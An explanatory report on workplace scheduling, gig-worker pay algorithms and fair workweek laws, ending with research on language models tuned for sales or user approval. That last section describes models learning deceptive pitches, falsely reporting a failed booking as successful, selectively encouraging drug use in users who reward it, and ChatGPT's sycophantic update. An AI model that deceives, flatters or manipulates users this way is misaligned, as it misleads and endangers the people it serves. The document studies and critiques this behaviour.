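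Schedules became only a little more stable. In weeks with the new practices, 41 percent of shifts started or ended at least 15 minutes away from the published time, compared with 46 percent in other weeks. Even so, the 2018 report estimated that median sales rose by 7 percent. The later peer-reviewed paper, *Doing Well by Doing Good*, gives a smaller and probably more reliable estimate: sales rose by 3.3 percent and hours of labour fell by 1.8 percent, so sales per hour rose by 5.1 percent. The 2018 report also estimated that the 19 shops took in an extra $2.9 million over 35 weeks. Using the later estimate, that would be about $1.4 million, still far more than the $31,200 Gap spent on extra staffing.

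Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* attributes the productivity gains to greater effort and less lateness. Managers had also noticed that workers were late less often, because people who started at the same time every day could catch the same bus. Experienced staff also became less likely to leave, although overall turnover did not change.

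The experiment can't show which of the measures mattered. The extra staff may account for some of the additional sales, in which case the result is partly about understaffing rather than unstable schedules. Clothes shops also depend on staff being free to find the right size, so a discount supermarket might gain less.

The results were more mixed for workers than for Gap. In *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report*, Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2019) found that workers rated their sleep 6 to 8 percent better. There was no clear average effect on stress, but it fell by 15 percent among parents and 9 percent among people with a second job. This makes sense because both groups have other commitments to plan around. However, subgroup results are more likely to be due to chance, and only 48 percent of workers answered the surveys.

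The sleep result could also be a fluke. The researchers tested seven outcomes, and seven independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have a 30 percent chance of producing at least one significant result even when nothing has changed. The result is more believable because evaluations of scheduling laws, with different workers and different methods, also found better sleep.

The experiment's weak point was pay, because the average worker did not get more hours, although about half of Gap's part-timers wanted them. At the experiment's peak, people in the treatment shops worked about 18.3 hours a week, against 19.9 in the comparison shops. Part of Gap's productivity gain therefore came from giving fewer hours to people who wanted more. The 77 people in the core group did gain, going from 21 hours a week to 26.

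### Why Gap's own numbers had missed the gain

Gap was trying to make money, but its scheduling practices were apparently costing it sales. The reason is that a head office knows every week what each shop spent on staff, but nobody records the customer who left because the fitting rooms were a mess. In the rainy-day example, cutting hours would pay off unless thin staffing drove away at least $400 of sales. If it drove away $200, labour cost would still be only 17.1 percent of sales, and the manager would seem to have made a good decision.

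Managers had strong reasons to watch that number. One told the researchers that when a shop exceeded its hours, an email went to the whole district with the shop highlighted in red.

The forecast can also hide sales lost to understaffing. Suppose a shop could sell $50,000 a week with enough staff but sells $48,000 because it is understaffed. Next year's forecast starts from $48,000. At 16 percent of sales, the wage budget drops from $8,000 to $7,680, which cuts another 20 hours. Sales may then slip again, and the data will seem to show that the shop never needed those hours. Williams and colleagues' 2018 report describes this loop, in which depressed sales become the basis for the next year's staffing.

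Gap also did not track the hours managers spent correcting schedules made by software that was supposed to save them time. At one large shop, the time needed to write a schedule fell from three days to four hours once shifts were stable.

Changes in customer traffic explained only 30 percent of the variation in weekly paid hours, although unpredictable customers are the usual defence of unstable schedules. Managers blamed much of the rest on head office. Promotions changed after the schedule was out, and one shop that expected 250 boxes of stock received 11. Before a visit from senior executives, one manager had to add 100 to 150 hours at four days' notice.

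Shop managers knew about these problems, but head office tended to trust the software over the managers. Vendors called managers' objections "emotional scheduling". Gap could have analysed its records for years without finding the answer, because nearly all its shops scheduled in much the same way. Comparing different approaches required an experiment.

Better information fixed only part of the problem, even though Gap seems to have hurt its workers by mistake. When the study ended, Gap cut its notice period from two weeks to ten days, and HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reported that the company had not committed to stable scheduling. Williams and colleagues suggest this is because cutting hours reliably improves this quarter's figures, while the lost sales come later and are hard to trace.

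### Making employers pay for late changes

Ten American cities and states have passed "fair workweek" laws, the first of which took effect in San Francisco in 2015. They usually require two weeks' notice of schedules and extra pay for later changes. Most also let workers refuse clopenings, and many require employers to offer spare hours to existing staff before hiring. Seattle's law makes employers pay half the wages for hours they cut at short notice. Under that rule, the shop would owe its three workers $80 for the rainy Tuesday, half of what it saved by cutting their hours.

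Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021), in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, studied Seattle's work scheduling law, which took effect in 2017. They surveyed workers at large shops and restaurants in the city before the law took effect and for two years afterwards, along with workers at the same companies in 24 other metropolitan areas. They estimated the law's effect by subtracting the change elsewhere from the change in Seattle.

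| Outcome | Estimated effect of the law, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| At least two weeks' notice | +11 |
| Last-minute changes without extra pay | −13 |
| Good or very good sleep | +11 |
| Very or fairly happy | +7 |
| At least one material hardship, such as going hungry or struggling with bills | −10 |

The law had no detectable effect on psychological distress. On-call shifts, clopenings and unpaid cancellations seemed to become somewhat rarer, but chance could explain each change.

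A 10-point fall in hardship is very large for a law that left more than 40 percent of covered workers with less than two weeks' notice. The researchers recruited people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and different kinds of people may have responded at different times. They also had no data from earlier years to check whether Seattle was already following a different trend. The effects were smaller when they compared workers in Seattle with workers just outside the city. That may be because employers changed their practices across the area, or because the main estimates are too high.

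Harknett and colleagues also predict from their results that the share of workers sleeping well would rise from 31 to 80 percent if all the unpredictability they measured disappeared. This prediction deserves little weight because the law removed an average of only half a type of unpredictability per worker, and they assume that removing three types would work in the same way.

Evidence from elsewhere supports the more modest claims. Ananat, Gassman-Pines and Fitz-Henley (2022), in *The Effects of the Emeryville Fair Workweek Ordinance on the Daily Lives*, collected daily reports from working parents in Emeryville, a small Californian city. The city's scheduling law made their schedules more predictable and reduced their trouble sleeping. They worked fewer but longer days, so their total hours hardly changed.

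The largest study of fair workweek laws covers Seattle, Oregon, New York City, Philadelphia and Chicago, and draws on surveys of more than 87,000 workers over seven years. According to Harvard Kennedy School, the share of workers with two weeks' notice of their schedules rose by 25 percentage points in New York but only 5 in Philadelphia. In Chicago, shift timing changes or cancellations became slightly more common and weekly hours fell slightly. Across the five places, the laws did not reduce cancelled or on-call shifts, and people stuck in part-time work got no more hours. In *Fair Workweek Laws in the U.S.*, Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez (2026) attribute much of the difference between places to local enforcement.

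Enforcement may also explain why notice improved while cancellations didn't. Anyone can see whether a schedule was posted two weeks ahead, but a worker sent home early has to know that the law entitles them to money and then ask for it. Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers' and managers' experiences with Fair Workweek laws can inform enforcement* reports that fewer than a third of covered workers who were sent home early received partial pay, a rate similar to that in workplaces where no such law applied. A shop that never pays this compensation has the same reasons to cut hours as it had before the law.

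Seattle's enforcement of its Secure Scheduling Ordinance led 44 employers to agree to pay 10,036 workers $9.7 million between July 2017 and July 2024, an average of nearly $1,000 each, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Office of Labor Standards Announces Seventh Anniversary of Seattle's Secure Scheduling Ordinance* (2024).

Critics argue that employers will respond to these laws by offering fewer hours or jobs. Schneider and Harknett's review of the research finds no conclusive evidence of this, but it includes several of their own studies. Some other studies are less reassuring. Yelowitz found that four of the laws raised part-time work by 9 percentage points, though the data only roughly identify which workers were covered. Kwon and Raman, using records from three large employers, found 12 percent less hiring in Philadelphia but no change in total hours. In Oregon, Gruber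 found no overall effect on employment, but women's jobs and hours fell while men's rose.

### Shelves with nothing behind them

Stock in a back room, like spare staff, protects a shop against a bad forecast. But it ties up money, and food goes off. Whole Foods, the American grocery chain, tried to do without most of it through a system called order-to-shelf. Staff ordered close to what they expected to sell and moved deliveries more or less straight from the lorry to the shelf.

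A company that tracks waste and stored stock has an obvious reason to order less. Suppose a lettuce costs $1 and sells for $2.50. A shop that orders ten too many loses $10, which it records as waste. A shop that orders ten too few loses $15 of margin, and some customers leave without lettuce, but its records show no leftover stock and no waste. Unless somebody also counts the empty spaces on the shelf, managers will keep ordering too little.

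In January 2018, Business Insider reported that Whole Foods employees blamed the company's order-to-shelf system for empty shelves. Managers walked through the shops with scorecards, deducting points for misplaced items and excess stock in the back, and questioned staff about sales figures. Employees described colleagues crying and said they feared losing their jobs over a low score. Whole Foods had promoted the system as a way to reduce waste and give staff more time with customers.

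Nearly all the evidence against the system comes from those employees, who spoke anonymously. They had good reason to, but unhappy people are more likely to call a reporter, and outsiders can't check which shops they worked in. Their reports of empty shelves are easier to believe because customers could see the shelves too, but the system may not have been the cause. Amazon had bought Whole Foods a few months earlier and cut some prices, which could have emptied shelves by bringing in more shoppers. To separate the two effects, Whole Foods could have compared how many items were missing in shops that adopted the system early and in shops that adopted it late.

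Staff distress depends less on the stock system itself than on how managers enforce it. Managers can run a shop with a small stock room without quizzing staff on last week's sales, and a scorecard can frighten staff even when the stock room is full.

### Small orders and short deadlines at Shein

Fashion retailers traditionally order large quantities months ahead and discount whatever doesn't sell. Shein instead orders a small batch of each new design, watches how shoppers respond in its app, and quickly reorders whatever sells. It can test a great many designs this way and keep the most successful, as it does with the games and countdowns it uses to sell clothes. This leaves fewer clothes unsold and can lower prices.

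Suppose a workshop can sew 400 dresses in a ten-hour day. A test batch of 100 takes a morning. If the dress sells well and the retailer orders 4,000 more, the workshop needs ten days at its normal pace. To meet a seven-day deadline, it must make 571 a day, which means working more than 14 hours a day. It could hire more people, but it doesn't know whether it will have any orders the week after. Like the shop on the rainy Tuesday, the retailer has avoided the cost of guessing wrong, and the workshop now has to keep spare capacity or work into the night.

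Public Eye, a Swiss campaign organisation, investigated small factories supplying Shein in Guangzhou, in southern China, for a report published in 2021. Workers described very long days and few days off, and gave similar accounts for a follow-up published in 2024. The hours they described far exceeded the limit under Chinese law, which is 40 hours a week plus up to 36 hours of overtime a month, or about 48 hours a week in all. Public Eye interviewed only a few people, so its reports are better evidence that such hours exist than of how common they are among Shein's thousands of suppliers.

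Shein said in 2024 that it was working to address the problems and had made significant progress. It had already confirmed part of the complaint after a British television documentary made similar allegations about two suppliers in 2022. An investigation commissioned by Shein found that people at both suppliers worked longer than local rules allowed, and the company cut its orders to them. The cuts punish the factory owners, but workers may also lose their income, and other suppliers' deadlines stay the same.

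Piece rates could also explain the long hours, alongside short deadlines. A worker who earns 2 yuan per garment, sews 15 an hour and wants to make 8,000 yuan a month has to work about 62 hours a week, however relaxed the deadline. At 2.5 yuan per garment, the same income would take about 49 hours. Many garment workers have moved far from home to earn as much as they can, and some may resist a shorter week unless the rate goes up. Long hours were also common in Chinese clothing factories before Shein grew large, and the legal limit has little effect if local officials rarely enforce it.

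Factory records, unlike interviews, could show how much each cause contributes. If the same workers put in 60 hours in ordinary weeks and 80 when a reorder arrives, the deadlines account for the extra 20 hours, and low piece rates and weak enforcement account for most of the remaining overtime. Fast reordering probably makes hours more erratic and lengthens the worst weeks, while low piece rates keep hours long all year. If so, longer deadlines alone would leave many people working illegal hours, and Shein would also have to pay its suppliers enough for workers to live on what they earn in a 48-hour week.

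## How do pay and dispatch algorithms affect drivers and delivery shoppers?

Unlike garment workers on piece rates, who usually know what each piece pays, an Uber driver often learns what a trip pays only seconds before having to accept or decline it. The next trip of the same length may pay a different amount. Uber's software also decides which driver gets each offer, so it affects both what each trip pays and how long drivers wait between trips. People who shop for and deliver groceries through apps face much the same conditions.

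### How a platform sets an offer

The software predicts how likely a worker is to accept a job at several levels of pay. It then makes the offer that best meets the platform's target, which may be low cost, fast pickup or a high margin. Kala (2025) explains that workers supply the data for these predictions each time they log in, wait, accept a job or turn one down.

This invented example illustrates what the method permits, not what any company is known to do. A passenger will pay £20 for a trip. One driver, Asha, has accepted many low offers, while another, Ben, has turned most of them down. The platform aims for the highest expected margin, which is the chance that the driver accepts multiplied by what is left of the £20 after paying the driver.

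| Offer | Chance Asha accepts | Expected margin | Chance Ben accepts | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 80% | £8.00 | 30% | £3.00 |
| £12 | 90% | £7.20 | 60% | £4.80 |
| £14 | 95% | £5.70 | 90% | £5.40 |

The platform would offer Asha £10 and Ben £14 for the same trip. If both are nearby, it makes more by asking Asha first, so Ben may wait longer for work because he holds out for higher pay. A platform that prioritised speed more, and required at least a 90 percent chance of acceptance, would offer Asha £12 and Ben £14.

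The software works the same way whatever Asha's reason for accepting low offers. She may live near the usual pickup points or be behind with the rent. Companies can use this method to find the lowest pay a worker will accept, much as they can use surveillance pricing to find the highest price a shopper will pay.

### What happened to Uber drivers' pay in Britain

Uber used to set British fares by time and distance and keep a fixed share, at first 20 percent and later 25 percent. It introduced what it calls "dynamic pricing" in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately, so Uber's share differs from trip to trip.

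The best evidence on what followed is *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), an audit led by researchers at the University of Oxford. It used data that Uber held about 258 drivers. People in Britain have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, made the requests on the drivers' behalf. The data Uber supplied covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

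A driver's hourly pay depends on which hours count as work. A British employment tribunal counted all the time a driver is logged in and available as work, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2021. Uber pays only for the time between accepting a trip and dropping the passenger off. The audit calculated pay both ways, adjusting for inflation but not subtracting costs such as fuel and insurance.

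| Average pay per hour | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The two rows imply that drivers were earning during about 60 percent of their working time before the change and 53 percent after it. If that share had stayed at 60 percent, pay including waiting time would have dropped only to about £21.50. Roughly four-fifths of the fall therefore came from longer waits, and the rest from lower pay while driving. Drivers who discussed the data with the researchers blamed an influx of new drivers. Extra drivers cost Uber almost nothing while they wait, and they help passengers get a car quickly.

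Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

Uber's mean share of the fare across trips stayed at 25 percent, as Uber had said, but its median share rose to 29 percent. Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips and lost money on others. It also tended to take a larger share of higher fares, which is not visible in an average of percentages. For example, if Uber takes 15 percent of a £10 fare and 35 percent of a £40 fare, its average share is still 25 percent, but it keeps £15.50 instead of the £12.50 it would keep by taking 25 percent of each.

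Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 to £11.70. Dynamic pricing can't account for all of the increase, because the earlier figure covers a period starting in January 2020, when Uber's share was still 20 percent.

Uber said it did not recognise the audit's figures, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). It said its British drivers had taken home over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from the same period a year earlier, and that they receive a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber earned. Total pay can rise while hourly pay falls. For example, if total pay rises by 5 percent and hours online rise by 15 percent, pay per hour falls by about 9 percent.

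The sample is a more serious problem. Britain has about 100,000 Uber drivers, and the 258 who volunteered had all signed up with a campaigning organisation. Drivers whose pay has just dropped have more reason to sign up, so the sample may exaggerate the fall. Binns and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic and the number of drivers. Uber could largely settle how much pay fell by publishing the average pay of all its drivers for each hour they are logged in to the app.

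Worker Info Exchange's international arm has filed a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam for drivers in seven European countries. *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (Booth, 2026) puts their number at about 241,000. The organisation argues that Uber's pay and dispatch systems make automated decisions that breach European data protection law. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that the claimants commissioned estimates from Oxera, an economics consultancy. Oxera put the fall in real hourly pay at £3.44 for affected British drivers and their average loss at £5,300 a year since 2021. The hourly figure is close to the audit's £3.14, but Worker Info Exchange was involved in both, so they aren't independent. An average for "affected" drivers may also leave out those who gained.

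Uber's share of fares seems to have risen further in the United States, from about 32 percent to 42 percent by the end of 2024, according to a Columbia Business School study cited by NELP (2025), a workers' advocacy group.

### Does pay depend on who the driver is?

The audit shows that pay changed, but not whether Uber would offer Asha and Ben different amounts for the same trip. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the law professor Veena Dubal argues that platforms do personalise pay. She defines algorithmic wage discrimination as paying individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using ever-changing formulas that draw on data about location, demand and the worker's own behaviour.

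Dubal objects that the practice is unfair, because it abandons the principle of equal pay for equal work, and that it makes workers' income insecure. Workers who can't tell what tomorrow's work will pay, or why today's paid less, can't plan around their income or rely on experience to earn more. Dubal compares such work to gambling and favours banning the practice.

This definition also covers higher rates at airports or on Friday nights, which platforms can set without personal data. It would be more alarming if platforms paid some workers less because they had learned that those workers would accept less, but there is little public evidence of this.

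Two brothers who drive for Uber opened their apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, but one was offered slightly higher pay (WFDD, 2023). Uber could have used personal data to set their pay, but a random price test like Instacart's or a change in demand between the offers could also explain the difference.

Uber's chief executive gave critics stronger evidence on a call with investors in February 2024, when he described targeting trips to drivers according to their preferences and behaviour, and "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Booth reports that Uber denies using a driver's record of accepting trips to set pay. Both statements could be true if Uber uses personal data to choose which trips a driver sees but not to set what each trip pays. Drivers who rarely saw the best trips would still earn less per hour.

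The audit provides some indirect evidence against large differences in pay per trip based on drivers' personal data. Binns and colleagues modelled pay using more than 60 features of each trip, such as distance, duration and time of day. Models trained and tested on trips from the same year explained 86 percent of the variation in pay in both 2022 and 2023, and 89 percent in 2024. If personal data had started to affect pay heavily, the trip's features should have explained less of the variation.

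Smaller differences are still possible. If pay varies between trips with a standard deviation of £10, the unexplained 11 percent of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about £3.30, so paying a particular driver £1 less on every trip could easily go undetected.

Binns and colleagues put more emphasis on another result, that models trained on earlier years often failed to predict pay after dynamic pricing began. They take this as a sign that drivers' experience had lost much of its value. But the pattern is erratic. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average would have, while one trained on 2017 trips did fairly well.

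An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of drivers to accept every trip for a month and the other half to decline poor ones. Pairs of drivers could then sit side by side and compare their offers, much as Instacart's shoppers compared prices.

### When a tip replaced the company's money

In late 2018, Instacart guaranteed its shoppers, who pick groceries from the shelves and deliver them, at least $10 for many jobs, but it counted customers' tips towards that minimum. A $6 tip could therefore cut the company's contribution from $10 to $4 and leave the shopper no better off. In one widely reported case, Instacart paid 80 cents for a job on which the customer had tipped $10.

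After protests, Instacart's chief executive, Apoorva Mehta, apologised in February 2019. He said that tips would no longer count towards shoppers' minimum pay and that the company would compensate shoppers for past jobs. DoorDash had a similar system until later that year, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $16.75 million to settle with New York's attorney general. The problem would not have shown up in a metric such as earnings per job, which counts tips as pay.

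Tips make up much of what couriers earn. *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling* (2026) cites an estimate that they supplied 36 percent of the median hourly wage in Los Angeles and San Francisco in 2022, and as much as 53 percent in Boston, Chicago and Seattle. Food delivery apps often show couriers the tip before they accept a job, so the tip works partly as a bid for service, and orders with low tips can sit waiting. Seeing the tip helps couriers avoid badly paid jobs, but a platform can stop showing it. Uber Eats did so when the Canadian province of British Columbia guaranteed couriers minimum pay in 2024, according to *Pricing with Tips in Three-Sided Delivery Platforms* (2025).

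### Speed on the road

Paying by the job rewards speed even if nobody sets a target. A courier who earns £4 per order makes £12 an hour if each order takes 20 minutes, and £16 if each takes 15. *Forced volatility* (2026), a study of riders for apps that promise very fast deliveries, found that longer distances tend to bring in more money, but spending more time on an order may not. The riders also earn nothing while they wait for the next order, so they may lose money by stopping at a red light.

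Nicola Christie and Heather Ward of University College London surveyed about 200 British gig drivers and riders, and nearly half agreed that time pressure could make them break the speed limit. The survey can't show how many crashes this causes, or whether people who deliver for conventional employers speed any less.

Delivery-time promises raised safety concerns long before apps. Domino's dropped its 30-minute pizza guarantee in the United States in 1993, after a jury awarded nearly $80 million to a woman hit by one of its drivers. A platform today could test whether such promises affect driving by lengthening its promised delivery times in randomly chosen areas. Crashes are too rare for a small trial to detect a difference, but couriers' phones could record speeding and hard braking.

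### What flexible hours are worth

Many drivers value being able to start and stop when they like. In *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), Chen, Chevalier and colleagues used Uber's American records to infer the lowest pay drivers would accept at different hours. They estimated that drivers gained more than twice as much surplus (pay above that minimum) as they would from a less flexible arrangement. Some of the researchers had worked for Uber, and the data predate its current pay system. Still, a large benefit is plausible for people who fit driving around children or another job.

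Flexible hours may be very valuable to some drivers but worth little to those who couldn't find a steady job. Mas and Pallais (2017) offered applicants for call-centre jobs different combinations of pay and hours. Most would not give up any pay to choose their own schedule, though the average applicant would give up 20 percent to stop an employer from setting it at short notice.

Flexible hours are a weak defence of unpredictable pay, because Uber's British drivers could already choose their hours when Uber paid them by time and distance. Flexibility is also worth less when a driver who logs in for a spare hour spends half of it waiting.

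### Minimum pay in New York and Seattle

The effect of a pay minimum depends heavily on whether it covers waiting time. The table compares two invented rules for a courier who is online 40 hours a week.

| Hours spent on deliveries | Weekly pay at $20 per hour online | Weekly pay at $30 per hour of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | $800 | $720 |
| 16 | $800 | $480 |

If a platform signs up more couriers and each gets less work, they spend more time waiting for orders. A pay rule that covers waiting time makes the platform pay for those extra hours, which would go unpaid under a rule that doesn't cover waiting. It also gives the platform a reason to stop people from logging in when business is slow.

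New York City set its minimum pay rate for restaurant couriers high enough to cover time spent waiting for orders. Enforcement began in December 2023 at $17.96 an hour, and the rate rose to $19.56 on April 1, 2024. The city reported that average hourly earnings, including tips, rose from about $12 in early 2023 to about $19 a year later, and that deliveries kept growing. The city had no comparison group, so deliveries might have grown faster without the rule. But the rise in hourly earnings, more than 60 percent, is too large to be mostly coincidence.

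Delivery apps in New York responded to the 2024 increase by limiting log-ins, and some moved the tip request to after checkout, which reduced tips. Couriers who could log in earned much more per hour, while those locked out lost some of the flexibility that had attracted them. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test for AI data analysts, includes a simulated delivery company that reacts to the increase by restricting when couriers can go online and paying less per delivery, though a simulation is not evidence of what companies do.

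Seattle's law, which took effect in January 2024, sets minimum pay for the time and distance of each job but does not cover waiting between jobs. Platforms added fees of about $5 to orders, and DoorDash said orders fell. *Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) compared delivery drivers in Seattle with drivers elsewhere. Pay per job rose, although lower tips offset some of the gain. Drivers who had relied heavily on delivery work completed fewer jobs, and their monthly earnings did not change. They also spent more time waiting and drove further between jobs.

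Seattle's drivers might still be better off if they earned the same money in fewer hours, but longer waits make that less likely. The results in both cities fit the audit's finding that waiting time can matter more than the rate for a trip.

### Colorado's vetoed ban on individual wages

Even with a minimum pay rate, a platform can offer one worker less than another, as long as both offers meet the minimum. According to Fordham Law News, Dubal considers this currently legal in the United States if it does not violate minimum wage or discrimination law.

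Colorado's legislature tried to change that in 2026 with HB 26-1210, the bill that businesses opposed for its limits on personalised prices. It would also have stopped companies from using personal data to set individual wages. According to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor rejects bill to ban individualized pricing, wages* (2026), it covered any technology that used statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to analyse "surveillance data", including information that companies observe or infer about workers. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg expected it to be the strongest such law in the country.

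Governor Polis's main stated reason for the veto was that shoppers would lose discounts, which has little to do with wages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had also objected that the bill could cover useful "compensation tools". That worry is reasonable if a ban is loosely drafted, since even a bonus for completing 50 trips depends on data about the worker. As with discounts, legislators could exempt bonuses that have published conditions and still forbid a platform from paying somebody less because they have accepted low offers before. To protect most American drivers, a law would also have to cover independent contractors, because platforms generally classify drivers that way.

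The bill would also have let people find out what data a company had collected and challenge the data its algorithm used, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026). These rights might have helped drivers as much as the ban itself, because a driver who sees only one offer can't tell that someone else would have been offered more. The Oxford audit was possible only because British drivers already had a legal right to their data.

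## What changes when a language model is tuned to sell or to please?

Recommenders, pricing software and scheduling software all choose from a list of options, such as people's posts or available shifts. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, writes its own options. Even if only two words could fit at each point in a 50-word sales pitch, there would be more than a quadrillion possible pitches, and a language model can write a different one for every customer.

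Many of those pitches are false. A recommender can only spread false claims that someone has already made, but a language model can invent a feature or flatter a potential buyer. Invented benefits probably help poor products most, since good ones have real benefits to describe. This is the dangerous case in the mathematics of Goodhart's law, where the least valuable options have the most inflated scores.

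### Training on simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win customers makes it less honest. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

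For each of 1,024 products, the model wrote two pitches. A third language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers, who commented on both pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the pitch that most customers chose. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. This could teach it which parts of a pitch had worked. They did the same with simulated voters and readers.

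Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on new material, and another model, GPT-4o, judged how often each was deceptive. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 percent would mean training made no difference.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
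| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. Populist language became more common in the campaign statements, and more social media posts encouraged dangerous or illegal acts.

The study's best-known result combines figures from two training methods, pairing a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. One method gained Llama 6.3 points and raised deception by 5.7 percent, while the other gained 5.9 points and raised deception by 14 percent. The election figures in the study's summary combine one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation. The "increase in sales" is also a margin over 50 percent in head-to-head contests,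 not a prediction that a shop would sell 6.3 percent more.

Llama's 14 percent rise is from about 23 deceptive pitches in 1,024 to about 27. It could easily be noise, because GPT-4o judged the pitches three times and twice found exactly the same rate before and after training. The rise for Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is much too large to be noise.

Deception also seems to have added very little to Llama's sales. Even if every additional deceptive pitch had raised the chance of winning from 50% to 100%, together they would explain less than 0.2 of the 5.9 points. Training must have mostly made Llama's pitches more appealing, with a few more false claims as a by-product. If so, a company could filter out the false claims and keep nearly all the extra sales.

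### How far to trust the judge and the audience

El and Zou's measure of disinformation is crude. The judge flagged any number that was not in the source, so it would flag a correct figure from elsewhere and miss a false claim that contained no numbers. For sales, it checked for text that recommends, justifies or plays down unfair or deceptive conduct, which does not directly test whether a pitch is accurate. In one example of misrepresentation, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, which may well be true, but the product description did not give the material.

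People checked 20 of the sales pitches and agreed with the judge on 18. But the judge had cleared only ten of the 20, which is too few to show whether it wrongly clears 3 percent of pitches. At that rate, it would wrongly clear more pitches than it caught.

The simulated customers had strange biographies, including that of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who wants to get back to her aunt and uncle. None could look up a product, return it or warn other shoppers, all of which make lying less profitable for a seller. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which also tests shopping agents on simulated people, cautions that they are unreliable stand-ins for real ones.

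El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by details such as age, education and income. Win rates rose by about as much as in the original experiment or more, and misleading pitches rose by an average of 18 percent. However, disinformation in campaign statements did not rise on average, and encouragement of dangerous acts fell slightly. The side effects of training therefore depend a good deal on the audience.

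When 38 people compared pitches for 49 products, they preferred the trained Llama's version 56.2 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers had. The participants were not spending money, though, and El and Zou did not test whether learning the facts would have changed their minds.

### Learning whom to mislead

An earlier experiment produced much more extreme behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Llama on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

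In another setting, users confided in the model as they might in a therapist, and some wanted encouragement to do things like take drugs. When only 2 percent of users would reward such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

This could appear as an improvement in an A/B test. If encouragement raises the share of thumbs-up ratings from 50 to 90 percent among that 2 percent of users and changes nothing for the rest, the overall share rises by 0.8 percentage points. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations will probably see at most two harmful ones.

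The obvious remedies were unreliable. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, though the trained model sometimes became manipulative in subtler ways instead.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that one of their four settings is unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people reward harmful advice. Its most worrying result is that a small number of such people may be enough for a model to learn the bad behaviour.

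### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

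OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses on several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. As with the weights in a feed, changing the weights of these signals can change which response scores highest. The table shows an invented case in which the score is quality plus a weight multiplied by the chance of a thumbs-up.

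| Reply | Quality | Chance of a thumbs-up | Score with a weight of 0.3 | Score with a weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.14 |

The update also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

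Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It decided to launch the model based on the automated and A/B tests, despite the expert testers' impressions.

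Those numbers were a less independent check than they seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their ratings produces a flattering model, which then scores well in an A/B test that uses the same kind of rating. The testers were useful because they did not make the same error.

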